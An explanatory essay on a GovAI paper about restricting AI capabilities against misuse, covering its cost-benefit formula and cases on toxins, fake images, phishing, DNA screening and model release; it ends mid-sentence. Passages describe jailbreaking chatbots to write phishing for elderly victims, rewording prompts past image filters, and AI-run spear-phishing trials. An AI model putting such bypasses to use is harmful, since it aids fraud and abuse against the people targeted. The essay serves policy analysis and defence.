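# "Protecting Society from AI Misuse": when restricting AI capabilities is warranted

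## What does the paper argue, and how does it decide when a restriction is warranted?

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* is a March 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, published at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. It considers what developers and governments should do when the same AI system can serve both honest users and criminals. They can let people have the system and deal with abuses as they occur, which is roughly how most countries treat fraud, or they can limit in advance what it does and who may use it. Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits in advance will be right for some AI capabilities, and they propose a way to work out which.

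When the paper came out, people were already using AI to automate fraud and make harmful fake images. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) had newer examples by that August, when they summarised their argument on GovAI's blog in *Preventing harms from AI misuse*. Senator Blumenthal had opened a US Senate hearing with a demonstration of AI impersonating him, and the AI company Anthropic had begun to test whether its systems could help someone design biological weapons.

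*Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) is a revised version of the paper for the journal *AI & SOCIETY*, with Moritz von Knebel as a new third author. Its abstract makes much the same argument as the 2023 version, with two important changes. It adds DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for, as an example of a restriction on something other than AI. It also adds a qualifier. In the 2023 abstract, interventions on capabilities are warranted when certain conditions hold, but the new abstract inserts "in some circumstances", which could mean either that the conditions describe those circumstances or that a restriction is only sometimes right even when the conditions hold. The second reading is a noticeably weaker claim.

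"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. This excludes accidents and incompetence, so a doctor who trusts a chatbot's wrong dosage has not misused it. The definition narrows the problem but also makes it harder, because people who intend to misuse AI will look for ways around any restriction. The definition doesn't specify who decides whether an outcome is harmful. When the paper discusses American export controls on AI chips, it refers to what the US government considers misuses and does not settle whether the government is right.

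Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training), run the model on their own machines and modify it. With structured access, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a controlled service, such as a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. The developer can then filter requests, keep logs and cut people off. Someone who has the weights can remove the filters, and Anderljung and Hazell stress that nobody can undo the release if severe harms come to light afterwards.

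### The Misuse Chain

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" divides a misuse into three stages, called the Misuse Chain, and society can step in at each one. Someone acquires the capability to do harm, then uses it and causes the harm, and then faces consequences while the victims seek a remedy. Suppose a group wants to flood a social network with propaganda written by a language model and posted under thousands of invented names in the weeks before an election.

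At the capabilities stage, the aim is to deny the group something it needs, most obviously the model. A developer can train the model to refuse requests for deceptive political posts, filter its output, or withhold the weights so that nobody can remove those safeguards. A government can also restrict exports of the inputs needed to build a model, above all computer chips, and a cloud company can check who is renting its machines. But propaganda also requires things unrelated to AI, such as social media accounts. A campaign that invents thousands of people needs an account for each of them, and a platform that requires a working phone number for every account makes the campaign more expensive, whichever model the group uses.

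"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" calls all of these "capabilities interventions". The term also covers measures that block nothing, such as a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that lets a platform recognise machine writing later. It is therefore broader than "restriction", which means limiting which capabilities exist, who can use them, or what they can be used for.

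Harm mitigation begins once the posts are up, when the harm depends on how many people see and believe them. Even without the model developer's cooperation, the platform can delete the posts, label them as machine-written or stop recommending them, and newspapers can expose the campaign.

Harm response comes after that. The platform bans the accounts, the developer revokes the group's access, and prosecutors bring charges if the country has a law that applies. Officials can also change their rules once they learn what happened. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until Weiss told them what he had done. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments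 now has CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep bots out.

The CAPTCHAs also show that the stages overlap. They were a response to one set of fake comments, and they also restrict the capabilities of whoever tries next. Banning an account is likewise both a response and a restriction. The chain is therefore more useful as a checklist of places to intervene than as a way to classify measures.

Responses to misuse can also shift losses onto parties who did nothing wrong. The US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 lets cardholders dispute any unauthorised charge above $50, so banks bear much of the loss and have a reason to invest in security. Punishment can also come before any harm occurs. The law punishes a failed assassin for attempted murder, and someone who breaks into a computer network in the US can face up to ten years in prison.

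### Why early measures are blunt

Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to act at the two later stages, because knowing more about how a text is being used makes it possible to stop misusers while inconveniencing fewer innocent people. The same paragraph can be propaganda, satire, a speech in a novel or a training example for a propaganda detector, and a developer that sees only the request often cannot tell which. A platform can see if four thousand new accounts post it within an hour.

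"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" gives the example of a user who asks a language model for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The user might be a criminal, or a security professional trying to find the vulnerabilities before criminals do. Anderljung and Hazell add a cruder case, a content policy that forbids a model to produce any text related to violence. It would stop some harmful output, but it would also make the model useless for analysing or writing violent fiction. Measures near the top of the chain can block whole classes of use in this way.

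Law enforcement follows the same pattern, since the police mostly find and punish crimes and seldom pre-empt them. But there are many exceptions. Internet providers block or slow traffic to piracy sites. Commercial drones come with "geofences", virtual boundaries at which the drone gives a warning and hovers in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, and treats some of the chemicals from the last step of production as weapons themselves. These examples show that free societies already restrict some capabilities, but not that the benefits outweighed the downsides. Deciding whether a restriction is warranted therefore requires a way to compare the two.

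The information argument has limits. Knowing more helps only if there is still time to act, and a platform that identifies a propaganda campaign the day after an election is too late to protect the vote. A foreign government that runs such a campaign can also ignore the other country's courts. Anderljung and Hazell claim only that later measures are *more likely* to be well targeted. The case for restriction begins where those measures would come too late or could not reach the culprit.

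### The formula

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. It calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and recommends that decision-makers estimate it as the product of two ratios.

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuses with the total value of beneficial uses, before anyone intervenes. Each total is a count multiplied by an average:

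Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

A ratio above 1 means that the capability currently does more harm than good. Both sides of the ratio should include effects on third parties, which can be large. If academics lose access to the most advanced models, society loses some of its ability to scrutinise them, and that loss should be counted as well as the inconvenience to the academics. Stopping misuse can also make a technology better for everybody. Justin Rao and David Reiley, economists at Microsoft and Google, estimated in 2012 that internet users would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in anti-spam technology. That much spam would make email much less useful to honest users.

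The Targetedness Ratio describes the measure itself:

Targetedness Ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The true-positive rate is the chance that the measure catches a misuse, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it mistakes a legitimate use for a misuse. The "effects" are what the measure does to the uses it flags. An outright block removes all the value of a legitimate request, while a demand for identification might remove only a little.

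It is easy to see why one would multiply the two ratios together. Write *M* for the number of misuses and *h* for the average harm of each, *U* for the number of uses and *v* for their average value. Let *t* and *f* be the true-positive and false-positive rates. Finally, let *a* be the fraction of harm that the measure removes from a misuse it catches, and *b* the fraction of value it removes from a use it catches by mistake. Then:

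Harm averted = *M* × *h* × *t* × *a*

Use value lost = *U* × *v* × *f* × *b*

Dividing the upper line by the lower gives (*M*/*U* × *h*/*v*) × (*t*/*f* × *a*/*b*), which is the Value Ratio times the Targetedness Ratio. So the product exceeds 1 exactly when the harm averted exceeds the use value lost. The formula is an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, split into a part about the capability and a part about the measure. People who disagree about a restriction can use the split to find out which part they disagree about.

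A total ban, for example, catches all misuse and all legitimate use and eliminates both completely, so *t*, *f*, *a* and *b* are all 1, and so is the Targetedness Ratio. The product then equals the Value Ratio, so a ban passes only if the capability does more harm than good. Otherwise, a restriction must affect misuse more than legitimate use to pass.

For the formula to work, the two "effects" have to be proportions, as *a* and *b* are here. If they are absolute amounts of harm prevented, the size of the harm counts twice, once in each ratio. The true-positive rate has to be the share of misuses that the measure catches, not the share of its alarms that are correct, which already depends on how common misuse is. Using averages also assumes that the misuses a measure catches are typical, which often won't be true. The authors concede that a watermark in AI-written text may stop only the less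 sophisticated actors, since others can have a second model paraphrase the text. If these less sophisticated actors also do the least damage, the formula will overstate the benefit.

The 2023 text also defines the Targetedness Ratio inconsistently. The equation divides the percentage decrease in harm by the percentage decrease in use value, but the definition in words reverses the two. For a measure that cuts harm by 50% and beneficial use by 5%, the equation gives a ratio of 10 and the definition in words gives 0.1. The equation must be the intended version, because "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" later says that measures with minimal effects on use have a *high* Targetedness Ratio, and because only the equation yields the comparison of harm averted with value lost. Someone who used the definition in words and multiplied by the Value Ratio would rank measures backwards and favour those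 that do the most damage to legitimate users.

A larger gap is that the formula has no place for fixed costs. Building a good classifier takes money and engineers whether it goes on to catch ten misuses or ten million. The authors know that interventions can require significant funds, and that they can also impinge on freedom and privacy, but none of this appears in the equation unless one squeezes it into the lost value of uses. It is not hard to add. If *H* is the harm averted, *R* the product of the two ratios and *C* the fixed cost, then the use value lost is *H*/*R*, and the measure is worth having when

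*H* × (1 − 1/*R*) > *C*

*R* is a ratio, so it can be just as high for a nuisance as for a catastrophe. The size of *H* determines whether the measure is worth adopting.

### Three conditions that favour restriction

Nobody had good numbers for most of these quantities in 2023, and "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" lists empirical estimates of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff among the questions for future research. It instead gives three qualitative conditions that make a capabilities intervention more likely to be justified.

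One condition is that interventions at the other stages do not work well enough. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons. Defending against them is difficult, and missile defence systems may make a confrontation more likely. Threatening retaliation works to some extent as a deterrent, but states would rather not depend on it because of the risk of escalation, so they try to keep the weapons from spreading. Anderljung and Hazell think similar reasoning partly explains American export controls on AI chips and chip-making tools bound for China. The US government cannot do much about what it considers misuse once the chips are in China, so it restricts the supply. In the formula, this condition affects the average harm. If platforms already remove most propaganda before many people read it, a restriction on the model can prevent only the harm done by the rest, so the calculation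 should count only that harm. Using the harm that propaganda would do on an undefended network would make almost any restriction look good.

Another condition is that the harm is large, either relative to the benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an application that used neural networks to remove the clothing from pictures of people, caused harm that was large relative to its benefits. "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" calls a restriction that destroys the whole value of such a system "a blessing, not a curse", and it puts models designed to strip watermarks from AI-generated images in the same class. Even a total ban is warranted in these cases. AI for drug discovery, by contrast, may do far more good than harm, but someone could use it to design dangerous novel toxins. A ban would be a mistake there, but the harm is large enough in absolute terms to justify a high fixed cost to find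 a measure precise enough to prevent this misuse without hindering drug research.

The remaining condition is that the measure be targeted, and here "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" favors interventions that barely affect use. Honest users lose little if a developer makes its model's outputs traceable, so that others can tell that a text or picture came from AI and perhaps which user asked for it. A platform can then label the material, and an investigator can find the person behind it. Traceability is hard to fit into the formula because it averts no harm on its own. Its effect depends on what platforms and investigators do with it, so one has to score it together with the measures they take.

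Structured access can also make restrictions more precise. A filter that judges one output at a time will often block legitimate uses and miss harmful ones, but a developer that monitors users over many requests can identify those who keep producing suspicious material, and investigate them or reduce their access. "Protecting Society from AI Misuse" adds that such detection often works best when its details, and sometimes its existence, stay secret, as with speed cameras or the methods tax authorities use to find fraud. That is plausible, but secrecy has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The paper calls for estimates of the tradeoff to guide decisions, and outsiders cannot estimate a detection system's false-positive rate if its details are secret.

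Anderljung and Hazell expect restriction to be warranted more often over time, because the potential harms will grow, some misuses will become harder to defend against later in the chain, and new techniques will make early measures more precise. But Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Anderljung, point out that measures which modify capabilities become less feasible as AI gets cheaper to develop. They put more weight on adaptation, in which societies learn to live with a technology's risks, as happened with road traffic and smoking. The two positions are compatible, because a restriction can become more desirable and less achievable at the same time. In the formula, the loss of feasibility would appear as a falling true-positive rate, as more of the misuse moved to models that the restriction did not cover.

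Both abstracts join the three conditions with "and", which suggests that all three must hold. In the summary post, Anderljung and Hazell write that capabilities interventions are most warranted when "some or all" of them hold. The looser wording fits their examples better. DeepNude needs no targeted measure, and they allow that even fairly blunt interventions may be worth their downsides if the potential harm is severe. A cheap watermark that bothers nobody might be worth having against quite modest harms.

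But "some" cannot mean that any one of the three conditions is enough, because a trivial harm that nobody can prevent at a later stage is no reason to restrict anything. The wording also leaves open the case people argue about, in which the potential harm is severe and later defences are weak, but the third condition fails because the benefits are large and every available restriction is blunt. The formula would settle that case if someone could fill in the numbers, but the conditions were supposed to help when nobody can.

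## What does the framework say about toxins, fake images and phishing, and how have those cases developed?

Anderljung and Hazell apply their three conditions to toxic molecules, harmful images and spear phishing, and conclude that some restriction on capabilities is warranted in each case. For toxins and phishing, though, they expect measures that don't target the misuser's AI model to help most.

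### Toxins

In 2021 two researchers checked whether MegaSyn, a model they had built for drug discovery, could propose poisons as well as medicines. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed over 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic, some more lethal than known chemical weapons such as VX. A predicted poison may turn out to be harmless or impossible to make.

Later-stage defences against chemical attacks are weak, because an attack could happen almost anywhere and punishment afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping the attacker at the planning stage. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest putting drug-discovery models behind an API with a filter that withholds compounds above a set toxicity level. Researchers working on antidotes could apply for approval to see these compounds. The model's owner would also log what the model produced and for whom, which could help the police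 stop an attack or trace the culprit.

But MegaSyn's makers used publicly available data and software, so a capable group could train its own model without using the API. The authors accept this, but think it is still worth reducing the number of people who could do harm. They expect more from order screening by companies that make chemicals to order. A molecule has to be made before it can poison anyone, so screening can catch a dangerous request whichever model the idea came from. Export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention likewise target the chemicals more than information about them.

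Developments in biology since then support that judgement. Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only 3% of biological design tools (AI models that predict and design biological sequences and structures) had any safety measures in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 13 such tools as high-risk. Eight of those are open-source, so it is too late to restrict them with an API filter.

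Order screening has got much further, but for DNA rather than chemicals. A DNA rule would not cover MegaSyn's molecules, which a customer would order from a chemical company, but it tests the same idea. Companies that make DNA to order learn who the customer is and what they want, so they can judge intent better than someone selling pipettes. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports that its researchers assessed more than 200 other places to intervene against biological threats and found none as promising.

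For about two decades this screening was voluntary, and the IFP team had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to its coworking space without a single question. In 2024 the US government told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered a stronger replacement in May 2025. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recounts in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

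The new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding must then buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers must also confirm who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the buyer's own lab, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

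The policy binds only people who receive federal funding, which would-be attackers have little reason to seek. An estimated 25% of legitimate US research on human pathogens also has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

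*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes biosecurity experts who welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but had reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse, but worries that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in labs. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly.

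California regulates gene synthesis companies directly. On 30 September 2026, its governor signed AB 1864, which requires these companies to verify their customers and check what they send out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The May version of the bill set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 and required companies to follow the 2024 federal framework, according to the Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). If the final law kept that requirement, it refers to a framework that the federal government has since replaced.

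The United States still has no national law requiring gene synthesis screening. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for one in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bipartisan Senate bill, S. 3741, would make screening mandatory for every company selling to American customers. House members introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and it is still in committee.

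Other countries are no further along. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the European Union to adopt a screening mandate in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI say they screen.

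IFP modelled the effect of a partial mandate on an attacker choosing among suppliers. It found that raising coverage from 10% to 20% changes almost nothing, because the attacker can go elsewhere. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60%, and the target is 80%. This assumes that the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen, just as car thieves couldn't tell which cars carried LoJack, a hidden tracking transmitter. Theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of the companies that screen. The new federal policy conflicts with that advice, since grantees must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone else probably can too.

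The costs look modest. A British analysis cited by IFP estimates that every £1 spent on mandatory screening would save society £3.50 in pandemic damage. The analysis is closer to a full cost-benefit analysis than to the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since it counts costs to industry and government as well as to science. Its result also depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of an attack, and there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. In the framework's terms, she is less willing than Anderljung and Hazell to give up on intervening at the harm stage.

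### Fake images

People could fake photographs long before AI, but a convincing fake took time and usually reached few viewers. Anderljung and Hazell think image generators and social media have removed both limits, but they are sceptical of the most obvious restriction, a filter on the words that users type. Someone who wants a violent picture can get around the filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. A filter that bans "breast" also blocks requests for the breast stroke. In 2023 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

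"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" predicts that such filters will produce many more false positives than true positives. Even a good filter may do this, because innocent requests are far more common than harmful ones. The rates of false and true positives, and the harm each blocked misuse would have done, matter more than the counts.

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" instead discusses measures that help platforms. The owner of a hosted model can watermark the pictures it generates as well as the text. A developer that distributes copies of a model can build a different fingerprint into each one, so that a picture can be traced to whoever received the copy that made it. Developers can also train classifiers to recognise a particular model's output, and keep them behind an API so that misusers can't easily practise evading them. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to delay the broad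 release of image models until safeguards like these exist.

Grok was a hard test for this approach in January 2026. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside his social network, X. From late December, users asked it to edit photographs of women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results in public replies. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition of a sexualised image included adults in swimwear, and the count could not separate images made with consent from the rest.

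Watermarks would have added almost nothing, because everyone could already see that Grok had made the pictures. The same company ran the model and the platform, so detection was not the obstacle to removing them. Grok was also a hosted service, which gave xAI all the controls that structured access offers, but xAI made little use of them at first, which shows that structured access restricts misuse only if the company is willing to use it.

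X eventually intervened at the capabilities stage. On 9 January it allowed only paying subscribers to request images in replies, and on 14 January it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes. This block avoids much of the trouble with word filters because the system can examine both the original photograph and the finished picture, and few legitimate users need such edits. It should therefore have a high Targetedness Ratio, if it works. Later that month, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, and most of their prompts still produced sexualised versions.

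Recent laws cover the making and sharing of fake intimate images, and plans have been announced to ban tools built to make them. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. That fits the paper's preference for platform removal, but the victim has to find the image first, and the Act does not forbid making it. In February 2026, Britain made it an offence to create such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to. The British government had also announced a ban in December 2025 on creating or supplying "nudification" tools, which are built to undress people in photographs. The paper's verdict on DeepNude supports such a ban, since these tools have almost no legitimate use. That verdict is harder to apply to Grok, a general-purpose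 product for which undressing people was one use among many.

California passed two laws in September 2026. One prohibits deleting digital watermarks, and the other targets fraudsters who make explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, according to the Governor of California. The watermark law protects the traceability that Anderljung and Hazell rely on, but it may not deter someone already willing to break a deepfake law.

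### Phishing

In spear phishing, an attacker researches a particular person and writes them a message that seems to come from someone they trust, usually to get a password or other sensitive information. The research and writing used to take hours. In 2018 two researchers automated both with a small neural network that wrote phishing tweets, and in a small experiment people clicked on them about as often as on human-written ones.

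Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a language model can refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing many legitimate requests, because a phishing email can look just like a marketing email. A motivated attacker could also retrain a model to write phishing emails. They still think it could help to monitor users of hosted models over many requests. It would also help if mail providers could recognise AI-written text, but OpenAI's detector, the best known at the time, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

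To see what rates like these would mean for a restriction, suppose a service handles 100,000 legitimate requests worth 1 each and 100 requests for phishing emails, and a misuse classifier flags 26% of the phishing requests and 9% of the legitimate ones. The two rates come from a detector of AI-written text, not a misuse detector, and everything else in the example is invented.

If the service blocks every request the classifier picks out, it stops 26 phishing requests and 9,000 legitimate ones. If each phishing email does 200 in harm, blocking prevents 5,200 in harm but loses 9,000 in legitimate use, a ratio of 0.58, so it does more harm than good. If each email does 500 in harm, blocking prevents 13,000 and the ratio is 1.44. Now suppose the service only flags the requests for review, and that this has half the effect on misuse and a tenth of the effect on legitimate use.

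| Harm per misuse | Ratio if blocked | Net benefit if blocked | Ratio if flagged | Net benefit if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.58 | −3,800 | 2.9 | 1,700 |
| 500 | 1.44 | 4,000 | 7.2 | 5,600 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 43,000 | 28.9 | 25,100 |

Flagging always has five times blocking's ratio, but at a harm of 2,000 blocking has a much larger net benefit. Switching from flagging to blocking then averts another 26,000 of harm and leaves legitimate users another 8,100 worse off. The switch becomes worthwhile at a harm of about 623. So the ratio can show whether a measure is better than nothing, but choosing between two measures requires comparing their net benefits.

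Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures against phishing may be those that protect recipients. A mail system can use a language model to scan incoming messages, and can check, for example, whether the sender's address closely resembles that of one of the recipient's contacts. These defenses don't depend on whether AI wrote the message, so they work equally well against phishing from a model that nobody controls.

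Trials since then show that AI-written phishing has improved quickly. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 people. Those written by GPT-4 got 30–44% of recipients to click, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for deception. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) divided 101 people into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% to click, and emails by human experts got 54%. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help also got 54%, and with some human help it got 56%. The groups were small, so AI may be somewhat better or worse than the experts, but it clearly beat the generic emails.

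Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. They got commercial chatbots to write phishing emails, in some cases by working around the safeguards, and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 12 of the volunteers (11%) fell for them. That rate is much lower than 54%, but the recipients and the emails were different, so the gap is weak evidence of whether older people are more careful. The result also doesn't show how many would have fallen for emails written by a person.

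The paper's hope of limiting phishing depends on stopping emails before they arrive, which click rates don't measure. The 2024 trial's detection results were encouraging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, recognised well over 90% of the phishing emails in the test, including some that had looked harmless to people, and raised few false alarms. But Heiding and his colleagues also estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers target large audiences. If attackers then send more than ten times as many emails, more will get through than arrived before, even with a filter that stops nine in ten.

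## What does the framework imply for releasing models and publishing research?

A developer with a new model has to decide when people get it, what kind of access they get, and how much to publish about how it works. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps while watching how people use the model. With structured access, the developer runs the model as a controlled service. With publication restraint, researchers withhold a finding, or the part of it that would help an attacker most. A company can adopt any of these without the others. For example, it can open its service to everyone on the first day and never publish its training method, or publish the method and keep the weights private.

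### How the practices developed

Staged release became well known through GPT-2, the model that Max Weiss used on Idaho's Medicaid consultation. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its outside partners had learned by then. Readers found the model's text convincing, and extremists could have retrained it to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

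The delay restricted less than it seemed to. Weiss sent his comments in October, before the full model was released, so a smaller version could already fool officials. Two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. A trial like this also reveals mainly common misuses. A few months is long enough to notice spam, but probably too short to catch a misuse that happens once in ten years, however harmful it would be.

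GPT-2 also started an argument about publishing research. Many AI researchers borrowed their view from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually publish it after giving the maker time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They argued that this depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread easily. One software patch can protect millions of machines, but AI can also exploit weaknesses in people that nobody can patch, such as their inability to tell a fake voice from a real one. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume publication helps defenders more than attackers.

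In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It recommends that researchers describe the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research leaders look for these harms early in a project, and that conferences and journals consider them in peer review, with a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations cover who should consider harm and when, but not how much harm is too much.

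By then OpenAI had changed its approach to releasing models. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only through an API with a waiting list. Shevlane set out the theory behind this in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that a developer must control what people use a system for and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape that control. Structured access also makes staged release more useful, because a developer who sees problems at one stage can return to the previous one.

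### What the paper recommends

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" discusses publication restraint only briefly. It says restrictions on algorithmic insights are "likely to be blunt" but sometimes warranted. An idea such as a cheaper way to train models helps everyone who trains them, and once it is published, its discoverer can't control who uses it or how. The paper suggests that developers could keep a discovery to themselves if spreading it may do more harm than good. Conferences and journals could hold ethics reviews and require authors to consider how others might misuse their work. In extreme cases, governments might impose secrecy orders on patents.

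The US government already has that last power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. But a secrecy order applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent, and much AI research is never submitted for a patent. Conference reviewers have a similar problem, because authors have often posted their papers online before review. Looking for harms early in a project, as the Partnership on AI advises, is more likely to catch a dangerous finding in time.

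The paper gives more guidance on releasing models. It recommends that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and use the results when deciding whether to deploy it, although it warns that such assessments can't foresee every use. It also supports a norm of delaying the broad release of a generative model until it has "sufficient safeguards", but it doesn't define "sufficient", so it is unclear whether a detector that catches 95% of a model's text would have been enough for GPT-2.

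Anderljung and Hazell stress in their summary post that nobody can undo an open release. A developer that is unsure about the harms therefore has a reason to start with narrow access, which it can widen later. The same reasoning applies to publishing research findings.

### Deciding about a single finding

Neither the paper nor the post gives a procedure for deciding whether to publish a particular result, but the three conditions can supply part of one. Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets past most chatbots' safety filters.

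Whether later defences can cope depends on who runs the model. A company may be able to fix a hosted model within weeks if the researcher warns it first, which is a reason to delay publication that long. Nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded. The size of the harm depends on what the models can do without their filters, and the researcher may have no way to find out. Most readers would lose little if the researcher targeted the restriction by publishing that the weakness exists and how to defend against it, but giving working examples only to people who build filters.

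The conditions leave out the chance that someone else makes the same discovery, which Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis includes. It is possible to add this to the formula. As before, *H* is the harm averted, *R* the product of the two ratios and *C* the fixed cost, here the cost of reviewing the finding and vetting the people who ask for it. Let *q* be the probability that someone else soon publishes the finding anyway. Withholding then makes a difference only with probability 1 − *q*, so it is worth doing when

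*H* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − 1/*R*) > *C*

Suppose *H* = 900, *R* = 3 and *C* = 100. If nobody else will publish, withholding gains 600, well above *C*. If the chance that someone else will publish, *q*, is 0.9, withholding gains only 60, which is less than *C*. *R* is the same in both cases because a second publication gives the finding to honest users and attackers alike. But if criminals discover the method themselves and keep it secret, *R* falls, possibly below 1, because withholding averts less harm while still depriving defenders of the finding.

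The conditions also don't specify who should decide. If five teams have made the same discovery and four stay silent, the fifth team's choice determines whether it becomes public.

### The DNA screening paper

Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues faced this decision before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders failed to recognise some of them. They worked with the software's makers to improve it before they published. The improved software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

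Anyone can read the paper, but access to the sensitive data and code is tiered by how dangerous they are. People who want access apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, which checks who they are and why they are asking. Approved users sign an agreement on how they will use the material.

All three conditions support this arrangement. The potential harm is very large, the fix was incomplete, and most readers don't need the withheld material. The burden falls mainly on scientists who want to check the results and now have to apply first, and on IBBIS, which has to run the service, with an endowment from Microsoft. The researchers also had an option that is rare in AI research. They could warn the makers of screening software, because there were few of them and each could install a fix.

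### Access for verified users

For hacking, AI companies have had to build something similar around whole models. As Anthropic notes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams and criminals use the same skills to find software flaws. The company's generally available models therefore "block most cyber work", but security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted, so the company judges the person as well as the request.

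Anthropic began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose announcement raised fears that AI would break into software before anyone had secured it. It gave Mythos models only to organisations that secure critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. In October it merged Glasswing with a programme for other security teams, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports. The new version has three tiers:

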